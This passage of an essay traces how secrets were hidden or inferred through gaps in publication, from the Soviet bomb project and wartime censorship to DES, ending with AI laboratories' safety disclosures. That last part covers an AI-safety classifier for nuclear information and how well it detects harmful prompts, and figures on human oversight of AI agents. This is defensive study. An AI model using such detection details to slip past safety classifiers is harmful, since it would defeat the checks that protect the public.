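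Kurchatov went to Moscow that October and began reading the intelligence. According to Holloway, he took the MAUD report very seriously, concluding that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that the report's authors were obviously very good. On 27 November he advised Molotov to expand the uranium work widely, without promising that a bomb would succeed. The GKO ordered a search for uranium ore the same day. But then Kurchatov had to go back to protecting ships from magnetic mines, according to Dyakov and Gurevich, and the new project stopped almost as soon as it had started.

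*Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR* (1943), a progress report for Molotov in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists the laboratory in Kazan as organised. On 11 February 1943 Molotov signed a second order, which made Kurchatov scientific head of the uranium work and allowed some of the staff to move to Moscow. It also gave Kurchatov until 5 July to report on whether a bomb was possible. The government had asked the same question in September, and the new deadline was three months later than the first. The Academy formally founded Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 that April.

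Espionage probably mattered more from this point on. In March 1943 Kurchatov learned from intelligence material that plutonium might offer another way to a bomb, and he added it to the programme. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence shortened the whole project by about a year, but they add that the intelligence would have been useless without Soviet physicists who could check it.

### A small project until Hiroshima

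The Soviet effort remained tiny by American standards for two more years.

| Date | Size of the Soviet effort |
|---|---|
| Start of Laboratory No. 2 | 1 gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments |
| 1944 | 100 people at the laboratory, including support staff, and a budget of 4 million roubles |
| Early 1945 | Perhaps 1,000 people in the whole project, by Holloway's estimate |
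| May 1945 | Beria and Kurchatov ask Stalin for about 400 more people at the laboratory |
| 1951 | More than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction |

Uranium was the worst shortage. In July 1943 Kurchatov told Molotov that the country needed to collect 100 tons during 1944 and 1945. The plan the GKO approved for 1944 called for half a ton of uranium metal. A Soviet search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide only in 1945, hidden in a German town. Kurchatov said the find had saved a year in building the first reactor.

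In September 1944, Kurchatov told Beria that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). He had just spent a month studying some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, which described an unprecedented concentration of scientists and engineers abroad. Beria took over the project that December, but work sped up only slightly until the following summer.

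The Soviet government had known for nearly four years that the British considered a bomb feasible, and for much of that time that the Americans were building one, but it made the bomb its first priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put the project under a special committee with exceptional powers. The following January he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

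### The argument over credit

Soviet publications presented the bomb as the independent achievement of Soviet scientists and said that Flerov's letter to Stalin had prompted their work. Builo cites an academic book from 1980 for this official view. The story was convenient while the government was keeping its espionage secret, because it attributed Moscow's knowledge of a hidden foreign project to Flerov's reading in a library rather than to stolen documents.

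Documents released since the late 1980s have made this account hard to maintain. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Holloway describes a "bitter dispute" in Russia over how much of the bomb was due to scientists and how much to spies. He thinks national pride was involved as well as institutional rivalry. If the physicists had contributed little, Russia might seem condemned to catch up with the West by stealing or borrowing.

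Participants in this dispute tend to favour the people closest to them. The Academy's historians credit intelligence alongside Flerov and Ioffe, and count both men as the Academy's contribution. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, credit scientists and intelligence officers together. Builo, whose article grew out of his father's friendship with Starinov, treats the notebook as the trigger. Commemorative pieces such as the one in Scientific Russia focus on Flerov and present intelligence as confirming what he had already worked out.

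Holloway gives Flerov's letter less weight in his interview. When he explains how the order came about, he describes the neglected British report, then the news of German work, then Ioffe's draft, and does not mention Flerov. Goncharov and Ryabev concentrate instead on tracing the physical ideas behind the first bomb, which is why they argued with Shpinel about neutron-absorbing walls.

The evidence best supports a modest role for Flerov. He helped persuade Kaftanov, who persuaded or at least recruited Ioffe, and a joint letter from Kaftanov and Ioffe led to the order. There is no evidence that Flerov's famous letter to Stalin had any effect. His letter to Kaftanov was one of two or three things Kaftanov was considering, and the missing fission papers were at most one of the arguments in it.

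### If Flerov had not written

Without the letter, Kaftanov would still have had the notebook in April and the GRU's material in August. He already knew what fission was, and Balezin had taken the notebook seriously. Kaftanov would probably have consulted a physicist before long, though perhaps with less conviction. Beria's note might also have brought the subject to Stalin in October, unless Beria sent it only because he had heard about the order.

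The most likely result is a delay of some months. That would have mattered very little at first, because the order of September 1942 produced hardly any work before the spring of 1943. It might not have delayed the first Soviet test, in August 1949, either. Soviet officials did not know where most of their uranium would come from until 1946, when they found large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied, and starting the laboratory sooner could not have solved that problem. A delay of two or three years would have been much more serious, because Kurchatov used the early years to assemble a team and absorb the intelligence.

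Any official who consulted Ioffe would probably also have chosen the same people. When the secretary of the Academy's governing body asked him about uranium in 1940, Ioffe recommended Kurchatov to lead the work and listed Flerov, Petrzhak, Zeldovich and Khariton among the main specialists.

Kaftanov might have gone first to Khlopin, who was the obvious authority on uranium and had answered for the Academy when the GRU asked. He would probably have got the same discouraging answer as the GRU. Instead he went to Ioffe, and the Academy's historians think that Flerov's connection with Ioffe's institute helped to decide where the work would go and who would lead it. Kaftanov might have approached Ioffe even without that connection, because Ioffe was also a vice-president of the Academy.

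## How secret research can be hidden behind normal publication

Flerov could argue from the missing fission papers because American physicists had done little to disguise the gap. Economists writing about salesmen and company managers later worked out when an audience should draw conclusions from something left unsaid. Their reasoning also helps explain why some attempts to hide secret research worked better than others.

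### When the audience knows there is something to tell

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studied firms that know how good their products are. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studied a salesman who can conceal what he knows about a product but cannot lie about it. Both papers found that the seller ends up telling the buyer everything.

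Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $10, $20 or $30. The salesman has a test certificate that proves which it is, and the buyer pays whatever he expects the product to be worth.

1. If no salesman ever showed his certificate, the buyer would pay the average, $20. A salesman with a $30 product would do better by showing his.
2. The buyer then knows that a silent salesman has a product worth $10 or $20, and offers $15. A salesman with a $20 product now shows his certificate too.
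3. Only salesmen with $10 products are still silent, so the buyer offers a silent salesman $10.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". It depends on two conditions: showing the certificate costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

Secret research doesn't meet the first condition. A government hiding a discovery wants outsiders to underestimate what it has, so the worst case for a rival is that the discovery is important. A physicist with a trivial result can publish it, and readers may then suspect that a silent physicist has something better. But in 1940 Fermi could not have shown that he was hiding a carbon measurement rather than a bomb design without publishing the measurement, so he had to stay silent and leave readers unsure which it was.

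The second condition only sometimes holds. A buyer knows that every product has some quality, but a journal reader doesn't know which experiments people have done. Flerov could tell that physicists were withholding something because fission papers had been arriving every few days and then almost stopped.

### When there may be nothing to tell

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information to disclose.

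Suppose that half of the salesmen have no certificate, and the buyer can't tell which ones. Salesmen who can prove that their products are worth $20 or $30 still do so. Of those who stay silent, three quarters have no certificate and sell products worth $20 on average, and one quarter are hiding a $10 product. The buyer therefore offers a silent salesman $17.50. The salesman with the $10 product gets $7.50 more than he would if everyone were known to have a certificate.

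How investors explain a manager's silence can affect the share price. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) presents a model in which a stock trades below its expected cash flows if investors know that the manager is informed but finds disclosure costly, and can trade above them if investors doubt that he is informed.

The American silence about Japanese balloon bombs was ambiguous in the same way. In the last winter of the war Japan released balloons that carried bombs across the Pacific, and in January 1945 the US Office of Censorship asked editors not to report them. Sweeney writes in *Secrets of Victory*, a history of the office, that Japan could not tell whether the balloons were causing destruction or falling harmlessly. It went on spending resources on them for six months, although they were nearly useless. The cover was imperfect because American newspapers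 had already reported a balloon found in Montana, and a careful reader in Tokyo might have wondered why no similar reports followed.

The news blackout did serious harm at home. People telephoned a newspaper in St. Paul to ask about rumours, including one that parts of San Francisco had been wiped out. In May a balloon bomb killed a pregnant woman and five children on a Sunday school picnic in Oregon, and Sweeney thinks the blackout may have played a part.

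### How people read silence in an experiment

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. Senders also stated how they thought receivers would act, and receivers stated what they thought the undisclosed information was.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. The senders seem to have known this. Their beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting.

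In the salesman example, suppose half the buyers offer a silent salesman $20 and half offer $10. A salesman with a $10 product then gets $15 on average by keeping quiet, even though every salesman has a certificate and every buyer could have worked out what silence meant.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who look for foreign secrets in journals get very little feedback, and it can arrive years late. Flerov had to wait until 1945 for public proof that he was right. But wartime physicists have far more reason to be suspicious than players in a laboratory game. Oppenheimer, for example, was wary even of a German paper that seemed reassuring.

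### Publishing harmless results

The most obvious way to hide a gap in publication is to print harmless material in its place. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did this with local newspapers. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he explains that banning all mention of the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, would only have attracted attention locally. The Knoxville papers could therefore print items about Oak Ridge and its employees, mostly social notes. At Hanford, Colonel Franklin Matthias promised newspapers any news they could use if they didn't report the real story, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. He also promised to tell them when the secret came out, and did so on the day of the first bombing.

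Keeping fission papers in the journals would have been difficult because somebody had to write them. Breit's committee let some harmless ones through, but by 1942 most American physicists were doing war work and had little time to write more. The government could have asked a few of them to keep publishing minor results, but this would have taken scarce physicists away from war work, and the papers would have had to be good enough to convince a specialist.

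It is also hard to be sure that something is harmless. In 1945 the University of Chicago's student newspaper printed a profile of Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work there. Two intelligence officers told the editor, Abe Krash, that it could alert enemy agents to military research. Krash later called this preposterous, since anybody who had lunch in the university's main dining hall could see Fermi and Szilard there. He had a point about people in Chicago, but a printed profile could also reach readers elsewhere.

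### Cutting output gradually

A slow decline would have been harder to notice than a sudden stop, and fission research was already declining. After the 11 papers of late 1939, the editors of the *Physical Review* could have halved the number every six months, to about five or six, then three, then one. The subject would have seemed to fade away by mid-1941, and readers could not easily have identified a month when something changed.

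There is no sign that anyone planned a gradual decline in publication. It would have meant printing about ten more papers over eighteen months, and one bad choice among them could have undone much of the benefit. The June 1940 letter on neptunium looked harmless to its authors but helped German physicists. The decline would also have had to start before the important results arrived, and in 1940 the measurement of carbon and Turner's idea about plutonium came within weeks of each other. Even a well-managed decline might not have fooled Flerov, who knew how many questions about fission were still open.

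Newspaper coverage stopped more abruptly. *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) found that after Pearl Harbor the phrase "uranium atom" did not appear in the *New York Times* until 1944, except once in a review of the year 1941. In August 1941 the *Times* had reported a complaint by John J. O'Neill, president of the National Association of Science Writers, about government censorship, especially of uranium-235. O'Neill said that a ten-pound bomb of it would blast a hole 25 miles across, and that no scientist dared to discuss his work.

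At least one reader remembered O'Neill's complaint. In early 1944 Albert Leffingwell, an advertising man who wrote as Dana Chambers, published a thriller called *The Last Secret*. In it, a physicist tells the hero about a newspaper report on uranium-235, a complaint that the government had shut down further news of it, and a race with the Nazis to release the energy of the atom. Leffingwell drew roughly the same inference as Flerov, but he had O'Neill's complaint to go on. An official at the Office of Censorship asked the publisher to be more careful, and later dismissed the book as "a load of poppycock".

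### Secrecy over a whole field

If a government keeps everything in a field secret, a missing paper no longer shows that its author found something important. American patents worked somewhat like this after the war. When a government agency asked for a secrecy order on an invention, the Patent Office had to issue one. According to a report by the U.S. Congress, 3,435 orders were in force in the middle of 1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958, and the number then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. An outsider would have learned very little from one more secret patent among thousands.

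Inventions stayed secret long after anyone had a good reason to hide them. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 did not require agencies to review secrecy orders during the national emergency, which for this purpose lasted until 1979.

Broad secrecy can fail if the field it covers is too small or people already know too much about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff banned publicity for the Army's and Navy's experimental projects, including work in electronics, chemistry, biology and physics. The ban had what Sweeney calls a "boomerang effect" on journalists who had been writing about radar. They concluded that anything worth so much trouble to hide must be newsworthy. Although radar was a whole field to engineers, it was only one subject in the newspapers, and it disappeared while the rest of the war news continued.

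Byron Price, the director of censorship, thought a complete blackout on radar news made little sense, because much about radar had appeared in print before the war and the Germans and Japanese had radar of their own. In April 1943 the government released a statement of everything it was willing to reveal about radar, which at least gave newspapers something to print. But officials could still authorise stories themselves, and several prominent people did, including General Arnold of the Army Air Forces and the president's son James Roosevelt.

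### The decoys of June 1943

The Manhattan Project also tried to hide the important word in a list. At the end of March 1943, because newspapers were reporting on construction near Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Army first told the Office of Censorship about the project and asked for a complete press blackout. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the office's Press Division, replied that this was impossible because thousands of people were working on the sites and much of what the papers had printed came from public records. He also feared that a mandatory ban would make journalists curious.

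Howard suggested a confidential note reminding editors in the two states of the existing rule on secret weapons. Groves thought Howard's draft revealed "entirely too much". In June they settled on a nationwide confidential note that did not mention either site. General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, whistled when he heard how many people would see it, then proposed hiding the mention of uranium among harmless elements. Howard thought this was "a swell idea".

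Price sent the note on 28 June 1943 to about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. It asked them not to mention war experiments involving any of the following:

- "Production or utilization of atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting", or anything equivalent
- the military use of radium or other radioactive materials, heavy water, cyclotrons or high-voltage discharge equipment
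- polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium, deuterium, or their compounds

The decoy elements did little to hide the list's subject. Uranium, thorium and protactinium can all undergo fission. Polonium and radium can be used to make neutron sources, and deuterium is the heavy hydrogen in heavy water. That leaves ytterbium, hafnium and rhenium as decoys. (Groves remembered yttrium, which is not on the list.) Even thirty more elements would not have fooled a physicist, because the first item on the list named atomic fission.

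But the note went to editors, most of whom were not physicists. The trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* wrote after the war that the note "sounded like Greek", and that science writers who had been discussing uranium and cyclotrons stopped immediately. The decoys may have kept some editors from guessing which element mattered, but they did not prevent a sudden gap in the newspapers like the one in the journals.

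Groves resisted the list because it showed the press that the government was interested in these subjects. He later decided it was a wise and "absolutely essential" step, and he was probably right. Without it, an editor who had never heard of the project would have had no reason to stop a story about uranium.

The note's wording also caused trouble. That October the office's radio censors cleared a script from the Westinghouse Company because most of it concerned peacetime uses of atomic energy. They removed a sentence about a walnut-sized piece of uranium fuel but left in a description of a five-storey atom smasher in Pittsburgh. Jack Lockhart, who had succeeded Howard, could think of no better target for a saboteur than the atom smasher, and Groves was angry. By September 1944 Groves's staff had counted 77 published references to the project and related subjects since the note went out.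 Lockhart replied that there had been thousands of opportunities for others.

Some efforts to enforce the silence were themselves conspicuous. In September 1940 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an article on fission, "The Atom Gives Up", and security officers later asked libraries across the country to take the issue off their shelves. The request showed librarians who had never noticed the article that someone in the government thought it important.

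### Refusing to confirm or deny

The Associated Press was one of the few recipients to ask what the June note was meant to hide. Within two days, its New York office put the question to William Steven of the Press Division. After some prodding, he confirmed that the note covered things the War and Navy Departments were working on, and said the agency would undoubtedly know if they ever came into use.

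A flat refusal to comment would have given away less, provided that Steven's office refused such questions every time. Suppose officials are asked about a hundred rumoured projects, ten of which are real. If they deny the ninety false rumours and decline to comment on the rest, each refusal confirms that a project is real. If they decline to comment on all hundred, a refusal leaves the chance that a rumour is true at ten percent, but they can't correct any of the false ones.

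When an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has certain records, American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1975 a journalist asked for records of the agency's attempts to keep the press from reporting on the ship. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. By then newspapers had already published the story of the ship, so the refusal could not protect the main secret.

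Silence worked fairly well against local curiosity at Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a letter from the site's military commander, who had heard that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project at Los Alamos. People had lost interest after several months of learning nothing more.

John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, took a holiday in New Mexico and in March 1944 published an article about a guarded city run by Oppenheimer. He reported rumours that the scientists there were making chemical weapons, explosives, or a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Officials could not deny the rumour about the beam without being asked about the explosives. Groves blocked follow-up stories. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned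 that Raper was in his sixties.

The Axis powers don't seem to have done much with the article. Wellerstein attributes part of the project's secrecy to luck, and in an interview for WQXR's *Manhattan Project* he adds that Axis intelligence in America was poor. He also thinks it is very hard to pick out the true story among many rumours. Officials had left many false rumours in circulation by refusing to deny them.

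### Discoveries kept secret in cryptography

Government cryptographers could hide their work more easily than the physicists of 1940, because they had never published much. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. This idea is now called public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Ellis's colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974.

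Nobody outside GCHQ noticed anything missing, because it had no run of open papers on the subject that could suddenly end. Outsiders had no reason to think its staff were working on the problem, let alone that they had solved it. But the secrecy did not keep the idea from others for long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle in the United States in 1976, and others followed with a practical system within about a year. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until 1997.

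The American secret was harder to keep because the cipher that depended on it was public. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. The team already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful and unpublished method of attack, and had built the cipher to resist it.

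DES encrypts a block of 64 bits in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines bits of the message with bits of the secret key by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It then looks up the results in eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker who does not know the key cannot follow one message through the tables. But if he compares two messages, a and b, encrypted with the same key k, the key cancels out:

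(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

He therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing either input. Some input differences produce a particular output difference unusually often. He can eventually work out bits of the key by choosing many pairs of messages and following the most likely differences from round to round.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the defence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the team allowed at most eight of them to give the same output difference. A predicted pattern therefore survives each table it passes through at most a quarter of the time. If it passes through twenty tables that act independently, it survives at most about once in a trillion tries. The best published attack of this kind needed the victim's own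 machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

Coppersmith writes that IBM kept the design criteria secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the American lead in cryptography.

People noticed this silence, and many, as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer, took it to mean that DES had a "trap door", a weakness hidden on purpose. IBM and the NSA were actually hiding a reason to trust the cipher against this attack, which they could not disclose without revealing the attack itself. DES remained under suspicion for years as a result.

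According to an article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the published S-boxes resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than randomly chosen tables would have, which strongly suggested that IBM knew the method. Outsiders also worked out several of the design criteria by studying the tables. But people who had never heard of the attack could not measure resistance to it, and before 1990 a carefully arranged table could just as easily have looked like a trap door.

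Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and Sean Murphy published a version of it in 1990, shortly before their own papers appeared. Once Biham and Shamir had the method, they could see how well DES withstood it, but by then they no longer needed that resistance as a clue. According to a late note in their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Coppersmith revealed shortly before it went to the publisher that IBM had known about the attack in 1974, about sixteen years before the method appeared in the open literature.

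## What AI laboratories and governments disclose about safety research

Unlike GCHQ's cryptographers, AI safety researchers publish thousands of articles a year, so anyone looking for a gap in publication in 2026 has a large record to compare it with. But laboratories already withhold some of their work, often for commercial reasons, and a reader who overlooked this could mistake that existing practice for a sign of new secret research.

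### Where safety results appear, and how many

AI researchers usually post a paper first on arXiv, a free repository without peer review, and then submit it to a conference. The largest laboratories also publish on their own websites. Anthropic, for instance, releases a system card with each new model, describing the tests it ran beforehand. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk, roughly the danger that it acts against its developers' intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports on whether its systems could contribute to a catastrophe. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute publish the results of their own tests.

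*AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University research project, contains the broadest count by country. The count covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21 percent | 66 percent |
| China | 6,772 | 12 percent | 365 percent |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5 percent | 139 percent |
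| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4 percent | 119 percent |
| India | 2,327 | 4 percent | 1,481 percent |

The American share implies a world total of around 56,000 articles, or about 180 a week, compared with little more than two a week for fission in 1939.

Conference papers are a much smaller group. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. These numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract.

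Even so, the conferences would be a poor way to detect that a particular laboratory had stopped publishing. Since 2019, Google DeepMind's researchers have appeared on 107 of these safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. DeepMind's total averages little more than one a month, and the papers arrive in batches, so a laboratory could stop submitting for half a year without anyone noticing from the programmes.

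A halt in publication would also be hard to notice in subjects that have few papers to begin with. Of the roughly 2,300 conference papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and only three are on biological risk. A government would have much more reason to restrict research on biological weapons than on interpretability, but the loss of those three papers would leave the conferences almost unchanged.

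### What laboratories published in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a curve of the company's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report published on a Chinese technology news site, laboratories had treated such curves as among their most sensitive information. OpenAI's curve ran from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased internal model.

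Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree that each would not go below a certain loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve, including three unreleased models from August, September and November.

Kaplan also used the figures to argue that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. A laboratory could therefore comply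 with a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model. An outsider could not have judged how serious that problem was without the figures.

Anthropic had already published some unflattering material that September. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a company risk report that disclosed the failure named in the article's headline. Anthropic also disclosed that an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, had not been through the full set of safety tests. Senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the company's risk level.

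The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research AI was doing, how well people oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power. The company said it released the figures because the public could not see what was happening inside AI laboratories.

These disclosures are detailed, and some must be useful to competitors. They are also voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to measure and when to publish. The two companies measured loss on different collections of text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

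### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and competitors built their products on it.

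The reasons were mainly commercial. Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025) reports that, according to three former researchers, the company was most reluctant to share innovations that rivals could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Reluctance to publish unflattering results could easily affect safety research, since a paper showing that Gemini is easier to misuse than its competitors would be useful but would also embarrass the company.

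A fixed publication delay is hard to see from outside once it has been running for a while. If a laboratory finishes ten papers a month and starts holding each one for six months, readers see nothing for half a year and then ten papers a month again. Someone who started looking in the second year would see a normal flow of papers, all six months old. DeepMind's rule reportedly covered only some papers, so even the initial drop would have been small.

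### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer in some specific way.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, explains the decision at length. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks. Soares did not know whether it would also help people build more powerful AI, and he illustrated this uncertainty with two examples from mathematics.

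Soares compared MIRI's ideas to two others. Interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, keeps track of rounding errors but does nothing to speed up ordinary calculation. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to developing the programs that can. Publishing ideas like that might bring dangerous AI closer. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI's ideas were, Soares preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

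He also thought secrecy would help people work. MIRI's researchers reported that they avoided some lines of thought in case the results were dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. But MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

Outsiders were surprised but not especially alarmed. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought it was useful for one organisation to try this because others could learn from the result. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where the most popular comment was about the value of focus.

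A more suspicious reader might have concluded, with some evidence, that MIRI had found something important. Soares wrote that he was excited by the new work, and mentioned in passing that he had solved the original version of an old problem about how an AI could trust the successors it builds. He added in a footnote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually."

By December 2019 MIRI was describing its progress on the project as steady but the concrete results as disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top priority.

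Soares was unsure whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or their approach. Secrecy may have contributed, since outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but MIRI did not say so. The expected fundraising trouble does not seem to have been severe. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and spent slightly more than $7.4 million in total.

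Outsiders learned of the failure because MIRI told them. They could not have inferred it from MIRI's publications, because the institute kept publishing papers on other subjects and warned that these were unrepresentative of its research.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

Anthropic publicly announced its classified research with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, but did not disclose the findings because they were too sensitive. The research began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic first announced it that November, in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and said it believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

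The public therefore knew who was testing which models and why, but not whether Claude had revealed anything sensitive. People could infer little from the missing results, because Anthropic would presumably have withheld them even if Claude had revealed nothing sensitive. The questions alone could have shown which nuclear facts the government worried about.

After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA built a defence together, which Anthropic describes in *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to make a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

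Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the government, which could not share everything it knew with Anthropic, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 3.8 percent of all prompts that were mislabeled are the same prompts as the 5.2 percent of harmful ones that were missed, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the zero false alarms are less impressive than they look. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would still have had about a one in five chance of passing all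 80. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East. A second step, which looked at several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders could read about the method and its accuracy, but the list and the original test results stayed private.

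A political dispute then put the arrangement in doubt. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said only that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. By October the company was announcing federal work again, including $150 million for a government science programme (Anthropic, *Partnerships*). If reports on nuclear testing had stopped that spring, the contract dispute would have been a better explanation than an alarming discovery.

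### What American law allows

American officials can classify some AI safety research, but the rules are not well suited to private laboratories. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if they can describe how its release would damage national security. The order covers scientific and technological matters related to national security but forbids classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security".

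Officials could therefore classify a biological weapons study that they had paid a laboratory to do. Before classifying a company's own paper, however worrying, they would have to bring the work under government control, for example through a contract.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, says that the results of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where it needs control. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive excludes proprietary research, which includes much of what AI companies do. It is only a statement of policy, so a later president can replace it.

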